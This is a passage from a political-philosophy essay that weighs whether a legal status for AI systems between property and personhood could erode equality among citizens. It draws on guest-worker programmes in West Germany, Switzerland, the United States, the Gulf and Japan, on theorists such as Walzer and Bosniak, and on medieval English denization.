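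Any human online may now be mistaken for an AI system. In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials", which would let people prove that they are human without revealing who they are. An issuer, perhaps a government office that checks passports or a company that scans eyes, would give each person only one credential. A website could check that a visitor holds a valid credential and limit each person to one account. Because the visitor would have a different pseudonym on each site, companies could not easily combine their records about that person.

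Such a credential would be milder than free papers. It would hide the holder's name and origin, and officials would not pick people out by appearance because everyone would need one. But the Windrush checks also applied to everyone, and they hurt people without documents. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity. The man with dementia may have a passport but forget how to unlock the phone that holds his credential. Being unable to post a comment would do him little harm, but if he cannot reach his bank or claim his pension, he has lost part of his legal standing because a computer classified him as a machine. Adler and colleagues recognise the danger and recommend several competing issuers and fair access.

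Lawmakers would also have to decide who bears the burden of proof, as Virginia's judges did. If a website treats unverified visitors as machines, humans have to prove they are human. Requiring AI agents to identify themselves would shift the burden to the lower tier, but a swindler's agent would pose as a human.

Websites and banks already face this problem today, when AI systems are property. An intermediate status could make it worse, because a client would need to know whether the other party could be imprisoned or switched off. But it could also help, because an AI translator that could enforce its contracts would have a reason to trade under its registered identity. It could sue for its fee only by showing a court which agent it was.

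### Does the lower tier have to contain humans?

In nearly all of these cases the lower tier consisted of people. Some of the mechanisms depend on that.

| How the treatment spreads | Main cases | Needs humans in the lower tier? |
|---|---|---|
| Officials use an existing penalty on more people | Rome | yes for bodily punishment, no for seizing money or monitoring |
| A single system replaces two and keeps the lower standard | American prisons, on Whitman's account | no, if humans and AI systems come under the same rules |
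| A government moves members down | convict leasing, Britain, Kuwait | yes |
| Children inherit a lower status | the American order of 2025 | yes |
| Members have to prove their membership | free papers, Windrush | no, if the two classes are hard to tell apart |

Roman judges could send a free man to the mines because he could do the same work and feel the same pain as a slave. Many controls designed for AI systems, such as restoring a backup or deleting spare copies, would not work on people. Administrative controls transfer more easily, since software that freezes an AI agent's account without a hearing could also freeze a human's. A rule limiting which penalties a court could impose had protected Roman citizens from the mines, but judges avoided it by using a new procedure. A human debtor would need a similar rule that bound every institution able to freeze his account.

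Handling AI and human disputes in the same system carries a related risk. If AI agents bring thousands of small contract disputes, a legislature may create a fast online court for them and then send human disputes there to save money. Whether this hurts people depends on what they give up. A quick ruling on a translation fee may suit both sides, but a tenant facing eviction needs someone to listen to her. Competition for work can also hurt people when the lower class contains no humans, although citizens have usually raised that complaint against guest workers.

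Demotion was the most damaging mechanism in Kuwait, and it seems the easiest to block. A government can make a citizen stateless because stateless people are human. It cannot turn her into software, but it could give her the legal status of an AI system unless the law reserved that status for artificial systems.

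## Can a democracy keep a class of guest workers and remain egalitarian?

Most guest workers apply for their position, unlike slaves and helots. They remain citizens of another country, can usually go home, and in many cases earn several times what they earned there. If equality among citizens can coexist with any lower tier of people, it should be able to coexist with this one, and supporters of an intermediate status for AI could cite guest work as a precedent.

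### Live-in servants of the state

Michael Walzer gave the best-known argument against a class of guest workers in *Membership*, a chapter of *Spheres of Justice* (1983). He describes a rich democracy of the early 1970s, such as Switzerland or West Germany, whose managers cannot fill jobs that are exhausting, dangerous and degrading. They could weaken the unions until poor citizens had to take the jobs, or raise the pay. Instead, the government recruits abroad. The recruits come on fixed contracts with one employer, live in barracks and have to leave if they lose their jobs. Walzer thinks these restrictions are essential to the scheme, because workers who could settle and vote would benefit from the unions and compete for better jobs, and the managers would again be unable to fill the worst ones.

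Walzer compares such a country to a family with live-in servants, which he calls "a little tyranny". His argument has four steps:

1. A democratic state needs the continuing consent of the people it rules.
2. Guest workers live under the state's laws and work in its economy, but have no say in its decisions.
3. Signing a contract once does not give continuing consent, because a government can change the rules afterwards.
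4. So citizens rule guest workers as tyrants unless they offer them a path to citizenship.

Tourists and guest workers both obey laws they cannot vote on, but Walzer considers only the guest workers' situation tyranny. He argues that they come because they need the work, so leaving is only formally an option, and that deportation is a constant threat.

He allows that a state may make newcomers wait for citizenship, and that the workers may decline it. A treaty with their home country, renegotiated from time to time, might protect them about as well. He concedes in a note that the argument does not fit visiting professors and technical advisers, who can call on their home states for help. But he holds that a democracy that refuses to accept new members has to find its own citizens to do the hard work.

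### What happens to the citizens?

Most of Walzer's argument concerns the wrong done to the workers. He grants that the citizens of a state with guest workers may be equal among themselves, and says only that their tyranny, rather than their equality, defines what kind of state it is. His argument does not show that the citizens would stop being equal to one another.

The philosopher Christopher Bertram (2022) argues in *Democracy and the Representation of the Interests of Temporary Migrant Workers* that even if guest workers have no right to vote, excluding them from voting might wrong citizens in two ways.

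One argument is that citizens may have a right to live in a democratic society, and a society becomes less democratic as more of its adults lack the vote. In the Gulf states, where migrants are the majority, giving every citizen the vote would only create an oligarchy of citizens. Bertram admits he has no decisive answer to someone who doubts this right exists. In any case, all citizens would lose the same thing, so the loss would not make them unequal to one another.

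The other wrong does change the balance between citizens. In a town of 60 workers and 40 pensioners, all citizens, the workers have 60% of the votes. If 25 of the workers were guests without a vote, the remaining 35 would have 47%, and politicians would have more reason to please the pensioners. Bertram expects a milder version of this in ageing countries that rely on migrant labour. In Germany, the share of the workforce without citizenship rose from 9.4% in 2014 to 12.7% in 2020. He also argues that Britain would have voted to stay in the European Union in 2016 if the roughly three million EU citizens living there had all been eligible to vote.

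Bertram acknowledges that this second argument depends on migrant and native workers having similar interests. The two groups probably agree about safety at work, but they may disagree about how many more migrants to admit. The political theorist Lea Ypi has urged philosophers to consider native and foreign workers as a single class instead of setting them against each other. If their interests overlap, a guest-worker programme makes some citizens politically weaker than others, even though each has one vote.

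Citizens might also grow used to living above a permanent second-class group. Bertram quotes two philosophers, Valeria Ottonelli and Tiziana Torresi, who warn of "damage and corruption to the egalitarian and democratic ethos". This would become downward spread if people who had learned to rank residents began to rank their fellow citizens. But this is a prediction about psychology, and Bertram notes that Ottonelli and Torresi mention it only in passing.

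### Can a border rule stay at the border?

Many liberals hope to combine strict rules about who may enter a country with equal treatment for everyone inside it. The legal scholar Linda Bosniak calls this model "hard-on-the-outside and soft-on-the-inside" in *Being Here* (2007). Lawmakers might want a similar model for AI, with strict rules about which systems may operate and fair treatment for those that do.

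Bosniak sympathises with the model but thinks the separation fails, because governments also enforce borders by deporting people who are already inside. In her words, the border "follows the immigrant into the national geographic space". Immigrants without papers have many legal rights they dare not use, because a complaint could bring them to the attention of the immigration authorities. Lawmakers and courts argue over whether a driving licence or compensation for a workplace injury is a matter of border control or equality.

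Lawful residents face a weaker form of the same problem. In *Status Non-Citizens*, Bosniak (2017) identifies conditional presence as the main feature of life without citizenship. A foreigner keeps whatever other rights she has only while the state chooses not to expel her.

She is mainly concerned with how this affects non-citizens, but she mentions that officials sometimes deport citizens by mistake. Such mistakes are serious, as the Windrush scandal showed, but they damage equal status less than the Roman penalties did. A wrongly deported citizen still has a right to return that a court can enforce, which a poor Roman in the mines did not have.

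Shutdown is to the AI translator what deportation is to a guest worker. A client who owed it money could threaten to report it to the authority that can shut it down, much as an employer can threaten to report a worker. If the threat worked, the client would get the translation for free, and human translators would have to compete with a rival that clients could avoid paying. A legislature could reduce this danger by allowing a shutdown only for reasons of public safety and only after a hearing, but it could eliminate the danger only by giving up the power to shut the AI down.

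AI also makes it harder to base rights on presence in a territory. The translator might run on a server in Ireland for clients in Ohio. American law already treats some people detained at the border as if they had never entered, and a government could more easily claim that software never entered. Bosniak considers the alternative that anyone subject to a state's power should have protection against it, wherever they are. That principle could apply to the translator without anyone having to decide where it is.

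### Is a lower place better than none?

Defenders of guest work object that Walzer's rule, under which every worker a country admits must eventually become a full member, may lead voters to admit fewer workers. People who then stay in Bangladesh or the Philippines avoid second-class status abroad, but they are poorer than they would have been as guest workers.

Howard Chang, in *Guest Workers and Justice in a Second-Best World* (2008), thinks justice calls for more liberal immigration policies, but he supports guest work as an improvement on exclusion because voters will not accept those policies. Under his proposal, guest workers could change employers, bring their immediate families and apply for citizenship after a long enough stay, so he and Walzer disagree mostly about how long they should wait for citizenship. Daniel Bell defends programmes with harsher terms, like those in Hong Kong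 and Singapore, whose Filipina domestic workers are the subject of Dissent's *Equal Rights for Foreign Resident Workers?*.

Javier Hidalgo, in *An Argument for Guest Worker Programs*, argues that guest status can protect equality among citizens. He thinks that citizens have a special duty to limit inequality among themselves, and that rich countries must admit many low-skilled migrants to meet their duties to the world's poor. These duties can conflict. Hidalgo cites an estimate that immigration lowered the wages of some low-skilled Americans, such as high-school dropouts, by nearly 9%, though he accepts that such findings are open to dispute. A guest-worker programme could limit migrants to jobs that few citizens want and exclude them from most welfare benefits, which might preserve support for the welfare state.

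He also reports an argument by the economists Michael Kremer and Stanley Watt that foreign domestic workers can narrow pay gaps between citizens. When families hire help at home, a larger number of educated women take paid jobs. They compete with other educated workers, whose wages fall towards those of everyone else.

This resembles the bargain in colonial Virginia, but it is more defensible because the outsiders also gain. Hidalgo cites estimates that low-skilled Mexicans raise their wages by more than 400% when they move to the United States. But smaller pay gaps would not ensure equal status. Hidalgo concedes that guest worker programmes without serious domination may be hard to create and maintain, and he thinks it is no coincidence that several places with very large programmes are not fully democratic.

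The law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl accept more inequality than Hidalgo does. In *A Radical Solution to Global Income Inequality*, published in The New Republic, they propose that rich democracies learn from the Gulf states, whose system they openly call a caste system. Migrants make up about 85% of the population of the United Arab Emirates. By their figures, a migrant there earns roughly $5,000 a year, five times what he would earn at home and a sixtieth of what an Emirati national receives. A later paper, *The Openness-Equality Trade-Off in Global Redistribution*, calculates that the rich democracies would reduce global inequality more by copying the Gulf than by abolishing all inequality within their own borders.

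Posner and Weyl concede that inequality inside these democracies would increase dramatically and might undermine their liberal character, but they think the gain to the poorest people would be worth it. They doubt that a democracy can keep a large lower tier and remain egalitarian, so their argument is not evidence that it can.

### Workers who plan to leave

Valeria Ottonelli and Tiziana Torresi reject the assumption, shared by Walzer and many of his opponents, that full membership is the best thing a country can offer. Their book *The Right Not to Stay* is about people who go abroad to earn money for a house, a business or their children's education at home. Learning a new political system would take time and money that these migrants want to spend elsewhere. In *Reply to Critics*, Ottonelli and Torresi (2022) instead propose special rights that would protect the migrants at work, let them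 leave a bad job and make it easier for them to go home.

They also reply to Bertram that giving temporary workers the vote would do little for them or for citizens who share their interests, because politicians have little reason to court people who will have left by the next election. They expect trade unions to represent those interests better.

Christine Straehle (2022), in *Differentiated Rights, Marginalization, and the Right Not to Stay*, doubts that so many workers want to leave. Canada's former programme for live-in caregivers offered permanent residence, and about 90% of the women in it applied. They may have differed from workers who choose strictly temporary schemes, but the figure suggests that some people plan to go home because they haven't been offered the chance to stay. Straehle adds that a worker who freely chooses to stay on the margins still contributes to a two-tier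 society. David Miller, in *Accommodating the Life Plans of Temporary Migrants*, objects that a liberal state must protect these workers' rights but has no duty to make their plans succeed.

Joseph Carens argues that a worker's original plans matter less as time passes. In a passage in Crooked Timber's *The Ethics of Immigration Symposium* (2014), he bases legal rights on "the social membership that comes from residence over time". People make friends, raise children and form plans where they live, regardless of what they signed on arrival. Bosniak quotes his summary, "the longer the stay, the stronger the claim", and notes that he applies it even to people who settled without permission.

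This principle condemns permanent guest status but allows a short period with fewer rights. Anna Stilz, in *Guestworkers and second-class citizenship*, is also less strict than Walzer. She considers three objections: that guest workers cannot give up a claim to membership, that employers exploit them, and that the arrangement subjects them to domination. She concludes that none of these rules out every restriction on their rights.

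Carens's principle also gives governments a reason to keep stays short. Bertram reports that some economists favour time-limited visas so that no worker stays long enough to have a plausible claim to political rights. This would create a permanent class of workers whose members keep changing, which Walzer explicitly rejects.

### A guest with no home

With an intermediate status, the AI translator would resemble a guest worker in that it would earn money, obey local law and have no vote. But it would have no home country or earlier life, and nobody could have asked for its consent before making it.

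Without these, the argument from consent fails. A nanny in Manila can compare a contract in Singapore with the life she already has, and refuse the contract. The translator's maker sets its terms before it exists, and may also shape what it will want. The translator is like a metic's child, who was born in Athens into a status that only the parents had accepted, and Walzer thinks no contract could justify that. Someone could later ask the translator whether it wanted to continue, but its agreement would mean little if the alternative were deletion.

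The argument that guest workers benefit from their status applies only partly to AI systems. A guest worker is better off than she was at home, but the AI translator did not exist before it was made. If its maker could justify any terms by saying that it would not otherwise exist, a couple could justify having a child to be their servant in the same way. It is more useful to compare an intermediate status with being property. A system that already exists, and has interests of its own, would gain from being able to keep its earnings and enforce its contracts. Chang's reasoning then applies, since an intermediate status may be the best that voters will accept. But Chang's host country offers workers a way out of poverty in another country, while a society that gives an AI system a better status than property is relieving a condition that it imposed.

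Posner and Weyl's argument doesn't apply to the AI translator, which has no poor family to support and comes from no poor country. A government could tax its earnings and send the money to Bangladesh, but it could also tax a company that owned the translator. Hidalgo's point about narrower pay gaps isn't a reason to give AI systems a higher status either. If AI helpers at home let more women take paid work, they would do so even if the law treated them as property. His idea of limiting guests to certain jobs does apply, and might protect human translators from some of the competition.

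Ottonelli and Torresi's proposal depends on guest workers having a life elsewhere, which the translator lacks. Their more general idea, that equal treatment can require different rights, does not depend on having a home country. It supports Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's view that AI persons might need different rights from humans without ranking below them. The case of Canada's caregivers shows the danger of deciding for someone else that she does not want to be a full member.

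Carens's principle doesn't depend on consent or on having a home country. If the translator had worked in one town for twenty years and cared about the people there, the terms on which its maker created it would matter less and less. If it cared about nothing, the ties would be one-sided and its claim much weaker. The principle also protects humans well, because it bases claims on time and relationships instead of intelligence. A man with dementia who has lived in the town all his life has as strong a claim as anyone. But a firm could prevent an AI system from ever building up a claim by replacing it every few years, as the economists' visas do with workers. The replaced system might cease to exist, whereas a guest worker whose visa expires goes home.

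Bertram's concern about workers' political weight would arise under any legal status for AI systems. As the systems took over jobs, fewer citizens would vote as workers, even if every system remained property. Giving the systems votes would help the remaining workers only if the systems wanted the same things as the workers and no company controlled how the systems voted.

Walzer's argument depends most on whether the AI translator is a person. If it is no more a person than a company is, ruling it without giving it a vote is not tyranny, since companies also obey laws and pay taxes without voting. If it is a person, the case against a permanent lower tier is stronger than it was for guest workers, because the translator could not leave and no foreign government would negotiate a treaty for it or come to its aid. Citizens would then have to offer it a path to membership, and such AIs might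 one day outvote them. Walzer tells democracies that do not want new members to stop recruiting guest workers. The equivalent for AI would be to use human translators, or software that nobody could reasonably take for a person.

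## What happened in countries that ran guest-worker programmes?

By the time Walzer published his argument in 1983, West Germany had stopped recruiting guest workers, and many who had stayed were raising families there. Other rich countries that took in workers on similar terms got very different results.

| Programme | Dates | Size | Could families come? | Way out of the lower tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
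| West Germany | 1955–1973 | 14 million arrivals | yes, after a wait | residence, and later citizenship |
| Switzerland, seasonal permit | 1934–2002 | about 200,000 workers at its peak | no | an annual permit after several full seasons |
| United States, Bracero programme | 1942–1964 | almost half a million workers a year at its peak | no | none |
| Gulf states | mainly since the 1970s | about 16 million migrant workers in Saudi Arabia alone | only for better-paid workers | almost none |
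| Japan, trainee programme | 1993–2027 | about 450,000 trainees | no | a different work visa |

### West Germany: from rotation to citizenship

West Germany signed its first recruitment treaty, with Italy, in December 1955, and treaties with Spain, Greece, Turkey, Portugal and Yugoslavia followed. It employed 166,800 foreigners in 1959, according to German History in Documents and Images' *"Guest Workers" in their Living Quarters in Frankfurt am Main (1959)*, and about 2.6 million by 1973. Officials planned to recruit workers in a boom and send them home in a slump. Under their "rotation principle", each recruit would leave after a year or two and be replaced. The German word *Gastarbeiter* carried the same expectation, since a guest does not stay, as Historisches Lexikon Bayerns' *Gastarbeiter (guest workers)* explains.

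Most guest workers left. *Labor Migration to West Germany* (Plamper, 2023) gives 14 million arrivals between 1955 and 1973 and 11 million returns. But *Working for Germany* (Alexopoulou) counts 2.3 million labour migrants who had gradually settled, much against the country's will.

German trade unions accepted the recruitment of foreigners on condition that they earned the same wages as Germans for the same job, because cheaper workers would have undercut the unions' members. Guest workers paid into the same social insurance and could join the same unions. From 1972 they could all stand for election to works councils, which represent staff to management. Even so, they did much of the hardest and worst-paid work, often lived in barracks, and began with a permit that tied them to one employer.

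Employers helped to defeat the rotation principle. Those who had trained Turkish workers did not want to lose them after two years, and in 1964 the government dropped the two-year limit from its agreement with Turkey.

In November 1973, during the oil crisis, West Germany stopped recruiting guest workers. A Turkish worker who went home could no longer count on being let back in, so many stayed and sent for their wives and children. The courts then made it difficult to remove them. In 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in favour of an Indian man whose residence permit the authorities had repeatedly renewed, until they refused on the ground that Germany was not a country of immigration. The court held that the routine renewals had given him a legitimate expectation of staying. In 1987 it struck down a rule that made newly married couples wait three years before a foreign spouse could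 join the partner in Germany, because the constitution protects marriage and the family. Joppke (1998), in *Why Liberal States Accept Unwanted Immigration*, calls this self-limited sovereignty, meaning that the state had the power to send people home but its own laws kept it from using that power.

Secure residence did not give guest workers in Germany the vote. German nationality passed mainly by descent, so a child born in Cologne to Turkish parents was a Turkish national. Under a law that took effect in 2000, such children became German at birth if one parent had lived in the country lawfully for eight years, and adults could apply for citizenship after eight years. In 2024 parliament cut the wait for adults to five years, let new citizens keep their old nationality and required only spoken German from the surviving guest workers. The lower status did give way to citizenship, but it took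 45 years from the first treaty to the law of 2000, and many of the original workers died without becoming German citizens.

### Switzerland's seasonal permit

A seasonal worker in Switzerland could stay for up to nine months a year. He could not change employer or canton during the season, and he could not bring his family. Some parents brought their children anyway, kept them indoors and told them to stay silent while the adults were at work, because a neighbour's report could get the family expelled. Estimates from the early 1970s put the number of these hidden children at 10,000 to 15,000. The historian Toni Ricciardi has since estimated that almost 50,000 lived this way at some point between 1949 and 1975. Some cantons did not let them attend school until about 1990.

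Swiss seasonal workers who completed enough full seasons could change to an annual permit, and after a further wait could bring their families. Even so, Ellermann finds in *When Can Liberal States Avoid Unwanted Immigration?* that unintended settlement was far less extensive in Switzerland than in West Germany, contrary to the usual view that a liberal democracy cannot prevent it. This was partly because earlier recruitment had left Switzerland with settlers its leaders did not want, so they wrote rules to prevent a repeat. West German leaders had no such failure to learn from.

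In June 1970, 46% of Swiss voters supported a proposal to cap the foreign population at 10% in almost every canton. The proposal failed, but the government tightened its quotas. In the recession of the mid-1970s, many foreigners lost their permits when they lost their jobs. Unemployment insurance did not become compulsory until 1977, so they had little to live on while they looked for work.

The seasonal permit ended in 2002, when an agreement with the European Union gave EU citizens the right to live and work in Switzerland. Italy had already negotiated better terms in a 1964 treaty. This supports Walzer's suggestion that a treaty with the home country might protect guest workers about as well as a path to citizenship, at least when the home country has something to offer in return. Workers from the former Yugoslavia had no home government in that position, and Switzerland stopped giving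 them seasonal permits during the 1990s.

### Braceros and the wages of American farm workers

From 1942 to 1964 the United States let farmers hire Mexican workers, known as *braceros*, on contracts that typically lasted between six weeks and six months. Employers had to pay the local prevailing wage and cover housing and transport, though some cheated. Almost all the workers went home. Mexican records show 189,528 departures in 1963 and 188,512 returns.

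The American government ended the bracero programme to help American farm workers. President Kennedy said in 1961 that studies had clearly established that it harmed their wages and job opportunities. A Berkeley sociologist told Congress that extending it was like "repealing the law of gravity". *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2017) recounts that the main evidence came from a 1959 government commission, which relied on anecdotes and ignored years of wage data collected by the Department of Agriculture. The commission's senior member had co-founded a eugenics society that wanted to keep Mexicans out. After the programme ended, the Secretary of Labor pointed out that farm wages had risen in 1965, but he did not check whether they had risen just as fast in states that had never employed braceros.

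Clemens and colleagues made that comparison using government archives that recorded the number of braceros in each state. They used braceros' share of seasonal farm workers in 1955 to measure how much the end of the programme would affect each state. The share was above 20% in six states, including California and Texas, and averaged about a third across the six. Other states had a few braceros or none. If braceros had been holding wages down, wages should have risen faster after 1964 in the six states than elsewhere.

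In a simple model, wages in a state that lost 30% of its seasonal workers would rise by about 12% if farmers could not adjust at all, by about 3% if they could buy more equipment but kept the same methods and crops, and perhaps not at all if they could change those too. The data ruled out the first two predictions. Wages in the six states followed much the same path as before, and if anything rose more slowly than in states without braceros. Farmers did not hire more Americans either, and arrests at the border barely increased for several years, so illegal migrants had probably not taken the braceros' place. Farmers had bought machines and changed what they grew. California's tomato growers, for example, switched to a mechanical harvester within a few years.

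This is good evidence against the view that prevailed in the 1960s, though state averages could hide losses in particular valleys or crops. It also covers only pay and employment, not bargaining power. The union organiser Ernesto Galarza complained that growers used braceros to break strikes, and the grape strike that made César Chávez famous began nine months after the programme ended. It is hard to establish from a single case whether the end of the programme helped to cause the strike.

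American farm workers already had fewer legal protections than other workers before the first braceros arrived, because Congress had excluded them from the 1930s laws that protected unions and set a minimum wage. On paper, braceros had guarantees about pay and housing that the citizens working beside them lacked.

The result suggests that laws meant to protect people from competition with AI might not lead to more work for them. If a legislature barred AI agents from selling translations, the agents' clients might switch to simpler software instead of hiring human translators.

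### Sponsorship in the Gulf

Migrants make up more than 80% of the private-sector workforce in Saudi Arabia, according to Human Rights Watch. There and in the other Gulf monarchies, they work under *kafala*, or sponsorship, which ties a worker's right to live in the country to a local sponsor, usually the employer. A worker who leaves a bad job may also lose his visa, and he may face arrest and deportation if his employer reports him as a runaway.

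The United Arab Emirates loosened the tie between migrant workers and their employers in 2011. Until then, a worker whose contract had ended needed his old employer's written permission to take a new job, and without it he normally had to leave the country. The reform allowed any employer to renew his visa once the contract expired. *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets* (Naidu, Nyarko and Wang, 2016) uses government and payroll records to compare workers whose contracts expired before the reform with those whose contracts expired after it. The workers had signed these contracts years earlier, so whether a contract expired before or after the reform was largely a matter of luck.

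Earnings rose by roughly a tenth for the workers whose contracts expired under the new rule. More of them changed employer, and more stayed with their old firm, because fewer left the country and the firm now had to compete to keep them. So before the reform, firms had been paying workers less than their work was worth to the firm, because the workers could not easily go elsewhere.

People who had not yet arrived did worse, because firms recruited fewer new migrants and paid them less. Firms probably did this because they could no longer count on keeping workers on low pay after the first contract.

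Other Gulf governments have also changed sponsorship, but how much is disputed. In October 2025, news spread that Saudi Arabia had abolished its sponsorship system, known as kafala, and the anti-slavery group Walk Free (2025) repeated the report. *Migrant-Rights.org Is Now MRRORS* (MRRORS Team, 2025) called the story false because key provisions remained in force. Since 2021, some workers in Saudi Arabia have been able to request an exit permit without their employer's consent, but the reform excluded millions of domestic workers. In April 2026, a group of UN experts called the system "fundamentally intact", according to SANAD's *UN experts urge Saudi Arabia to abolish the Kafala system*. The Saudi government maintains that kafala is gone, but advocates cited in *20-hour days, 2 hours' sleep* (Beltran, 2026) say employers still have unchecked authority over domestic workers.

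Kuwait has tightened its exit rules for migrant workers. Since July 2025, those in the private sector have needed their employer's approval to leave the country at all. According to International IDEA's *Employer-controlled exit permits introduced for migrant workers* (2025), they previously only had to notify the interior ministry, unless they planned to be away for more than six months.

African trade unions had brought a complaint against Saudi Arabia at the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency. On 13 November, *Qatar bis repetita* (Kunti, 2026) reported that major unions had agreed to drop the official complaints in return for a framework for labour rights. The agency had closed the case by 17 November, a decision that *Saudi Arabia/UN* (Amnesty International USA, 2026) calls premature. Kunti compares the deal with one that Qatar made before its own World Cup. Qatar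 then scrapped exit permits for most workers and let them change jobs without their employer's consent, so such a deal can change the law, although rights groups continued to report abuses there.

### More workers or more rights?

In *The Price of Rights* (2013), Martin Ruhs looked for the same trade-off in 104 labour migration programmes across 46 high- and middle-income countries. He scored each programme's 2009 rules on two indices. One measured openness, using features such as quotas, fees and the requirement to search for local workers first. The other measured 23 legal rights, including free choice of employer, unemployment benefits, family reunion and permanent residence.

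Programmes for highly skilled workers tended to be more open and to grant more rights. But Ruhs found that, among the richest countries, the more open programmes restricted some rights more. The Gulf states and Singapore are the extreme cases, admitting very large numbers of workers and granting them few rights. Ruhs explains that rights cost employers or taxpayers money, so governments that grant them admit fewer of the workers they expect to be a net expense. Sweden is an exception, because since 2008 its employers have been able to recruit workers of any skill level from anywhere, on wages that match Swedish collective agreements and with extensive social rights.

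A comparison at one date cannot establish that granting a right makes a country admit fewer migrant workers. Authoritarian governments may prefer many workers with few rights. The Emirati study is better evidence of cause, but it concerns one right in one country. Ruhs also scored rights as written in law, which can differ greatly from those a worker can enforce, and his indices do not measure how citizens fare relative to one another.

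Japan set up its Technical Intern Training Program in 1993, officially to pass on skills to developing countries. In practice the trainees staffed farms, factories and building sites. They could not normally change employer, and 9,753 disappeared from their workplaces in 2023. A new programme, Employment for Skill Development, is due to replace it in April 2027, with the stated aim of training workers for industries short of labour. Workers will be able to move to another employer in the same field after one or two years if they pass tests of skill and Japanese.

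The new programme lasts three years and prepares workers for a "specified skilled worker" visa. The lower grade of that visa normally lasts five years, while the higher grade has no limit on total stay and lets workers bring their families. A worker could spend eight years in Japan before his wife and children could join him. If Japanese employers respond as Emirati employers did, they will pay workers already in Japan more and recruit somewhat fewer new ones.

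### Did citizens become less equal?

Almost all of this evidence concerns the workers or wages. Nobody appears to have measured whether any of these programmes changed the equal status of citizens, such as how officials treated poor citizens compared with rich ones, or whether citizens with a class of guest workers below them in status came to rank one another. The best recent experiment, *The Benefits and Costs of Guest Worker Programs* (Naidu, Nyarko and Wang, 2023), offered jobs in the United Arab Emirates at random to some of several thousand Indian applicants. It measured the applicants' work, well-being and social relationships, not equality among citizens.

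The evidence about owner advantage is indirect. The sociologist Friedrich Heckmann estimated that more than two million Germans moved from manual to white-collar jobs during the 1960s, while foreigners took over the work at the bottom. This resembles Calhoun's claim that a lower class lifts everyone above it, although the foreign workers were not enslaved. But office employment was growing in every rich country, and we cannot tell from Heckmann's figure how many Germans would have moved up anyway. The figure also leaves out the Germans who stayed in manual jobs alongside the newcomers.

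In the Gulf, citizens who own businesses can profit directly from sponsoring migrant workers, and some sponsors sell visas, while many other citizens live on public salaries. This could widen the gap between citizens. Derasat's *UAE Labor Mobility Reforms Create Winners and Losers* treats Emirati firms and citizens as one group and migrants as another, which is reasonable for judging the reform but doesn't show how the firms' profits were divided among Emiratis.

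The spread of controls from migrants to citizens is no better documented. Until 2019 a Saudi woman needed a male guardian's permission to travel abroad, much as a foreign worker needed his employer's. But guardianship has its own roots in family law, and the resemblance does not show that either rule influenced the other. Kuwait's revocations of citizenship are a closer example, although they made citizens stateless rather than guest workers.

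Switzerland's record suggests that citizens can become more equal while guest workers hold a lower legal status. Only men could vote on the proposed cap on foreign residents in 1970. Swiss women gained the national vote the following year, and the seasonal permit lasted for another three decades. Nothing indicates that the permit helped women gain the vote, and it may have done harm that nobody looked for.

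### Why Germany's lower tier rose and the Gulf's did not

Democracy alone cannot account for the difference between West Germany and the other countries. The United States and Switzerland were also democracies, but the United States sent its braceros home and Switzerland kept its seasonal tier for nearly seventy years. Elections did little for guest workers at first, because they could not vote and many voters wanted them to leave. In 1983 West Germany's government offered some unemployed foreigners 10,500 marks to go home. The coalition elected in 1998 reformed nationality law, but its opponents collected about five million signatures against dual citizenship and forced it to compromise.

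Courts mattered more in the first two decades, because judges did not need the workers' votes or the public's approval. East Germany had about 90,000 contract workers in 1989, most of them from Vietnam, who lived in hostels under agreements between governments. Until that year, a woman who became pregnant generally had to choose between an abortion and deportation, and no independent court could hear her case. Few of these workers had been able to settle before the state collapsed. The two Germanys shared a language and a long tradition of nationality by descent, so their institutions probably explain much of the difference in how they treated foreign workers.

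West German unions supported guest workers out of self-interest, which gave those workers allies among citizens. In the Gulf, governments ban unions, close them to migrants or restrict them so heavily that they are meaningless, according to Human Rights Watch's *Gulf States* (2026), and migrants who strike risk deportation. The threat of deportation also weakens their other protections, because a deported worker cannot easily pursue a claim for unpaid wages.

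Families may have had the most lasting effect. A single man in a barracks could leave when his contract ended, but a couple with children in a German school had much more to lose by leaving. The children also had a claim to stay that did not depend on their parents' contracts, because they had never lived anywhere else. Swiss and American officials prevented such claims by keeping families out. Gulf governments let better-paid workers bring their families, but a child born in Dubai to Indian parents remains a foreigner and usually needs his own sponsor as an adult.

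Foreigners were about 6% of West Germany's population in 1973, whereas they far outnumber citizens in the Emirates. Emirati citizenship also brings a share of the country's oil wealth, so each new citizen costs the existing ones more than in Germany. Emiratis might therefore have resisted naturalising their workers much harder than Germans did, even if the Emirates had had courts and unions like Germany's.

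The AI translator would share some of the advantages that guest workers had in Germany. A client who had spent two years teaching it the vocabulary of his business would have the same reason to keep it as the factory had to keep its trained Turkish worker. If a public authority renewed its operating licence every year, its lawyers could use the reasoning of the 1978 ruling, if a court accepted that software can have expectations. But it would lack the advantage of having children at the local school. A legislature could also prevent even a claim to continued operation from building up by copying the Swiss seasonal rule and making every licence lapse for three months a year.

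## Which intermediate statuses for people lasted, and which collapsed?

Governments meant guest work to be temporary. Other intermediate statuses had no end date, and a few lasted for centuries. They are a direct test of the claim that a lower tier must eventually either rise to equality or reduce the status of others.

### Denizens, old and new

In 1271, during a trade dispute between England and Flanders, Henry III's officials were arresting Flemish merchants and seizing their goods. Peter Bonyn, a wool merchant from Bruges who had helped the king before, escaped this because the king declared that he would count as a denizen, or native. The protection applied only to that dispute, and he had to have it confirmed in 1274.

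A regular status followed a century later. Lambert and Ormrod (2015), in *Friendly Foreigners*, find that the royal Chancery developed letters of denization in the 1380s to reconcile national security in wartime with the interests of foreigners living in England. The holder swore loyalty to the English king and in return could own property outright and use the courts, but he still paid customs duties at the foreigners' rate. A higher status, naturalisation, came to require an act of Parliament. History of Parliament's *Becoming a citizen* (2018) explains that denizens paid higher taxes than naturalised people and could not take some jobs. They also could not vote for Parliament, and they could buy land but not inherit it. Their children born in England were ordinary subjects, so the class could continue only if new immigrants joined it.

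Denization faded once it gave people little that other foreigners didn't already have. An 1870 law let foreigners own land, and by then the Home Secretary could naturalise people without an act of Parliament. The last person made a denizen seems to have been the painter Lawrence Alma-Tadema, in 1873. The status had lasted almost five hundred years, but it is a weak test of whether a lower tier erodes equality, because many of the English were still villeins when it began and there was no equal status to lose.

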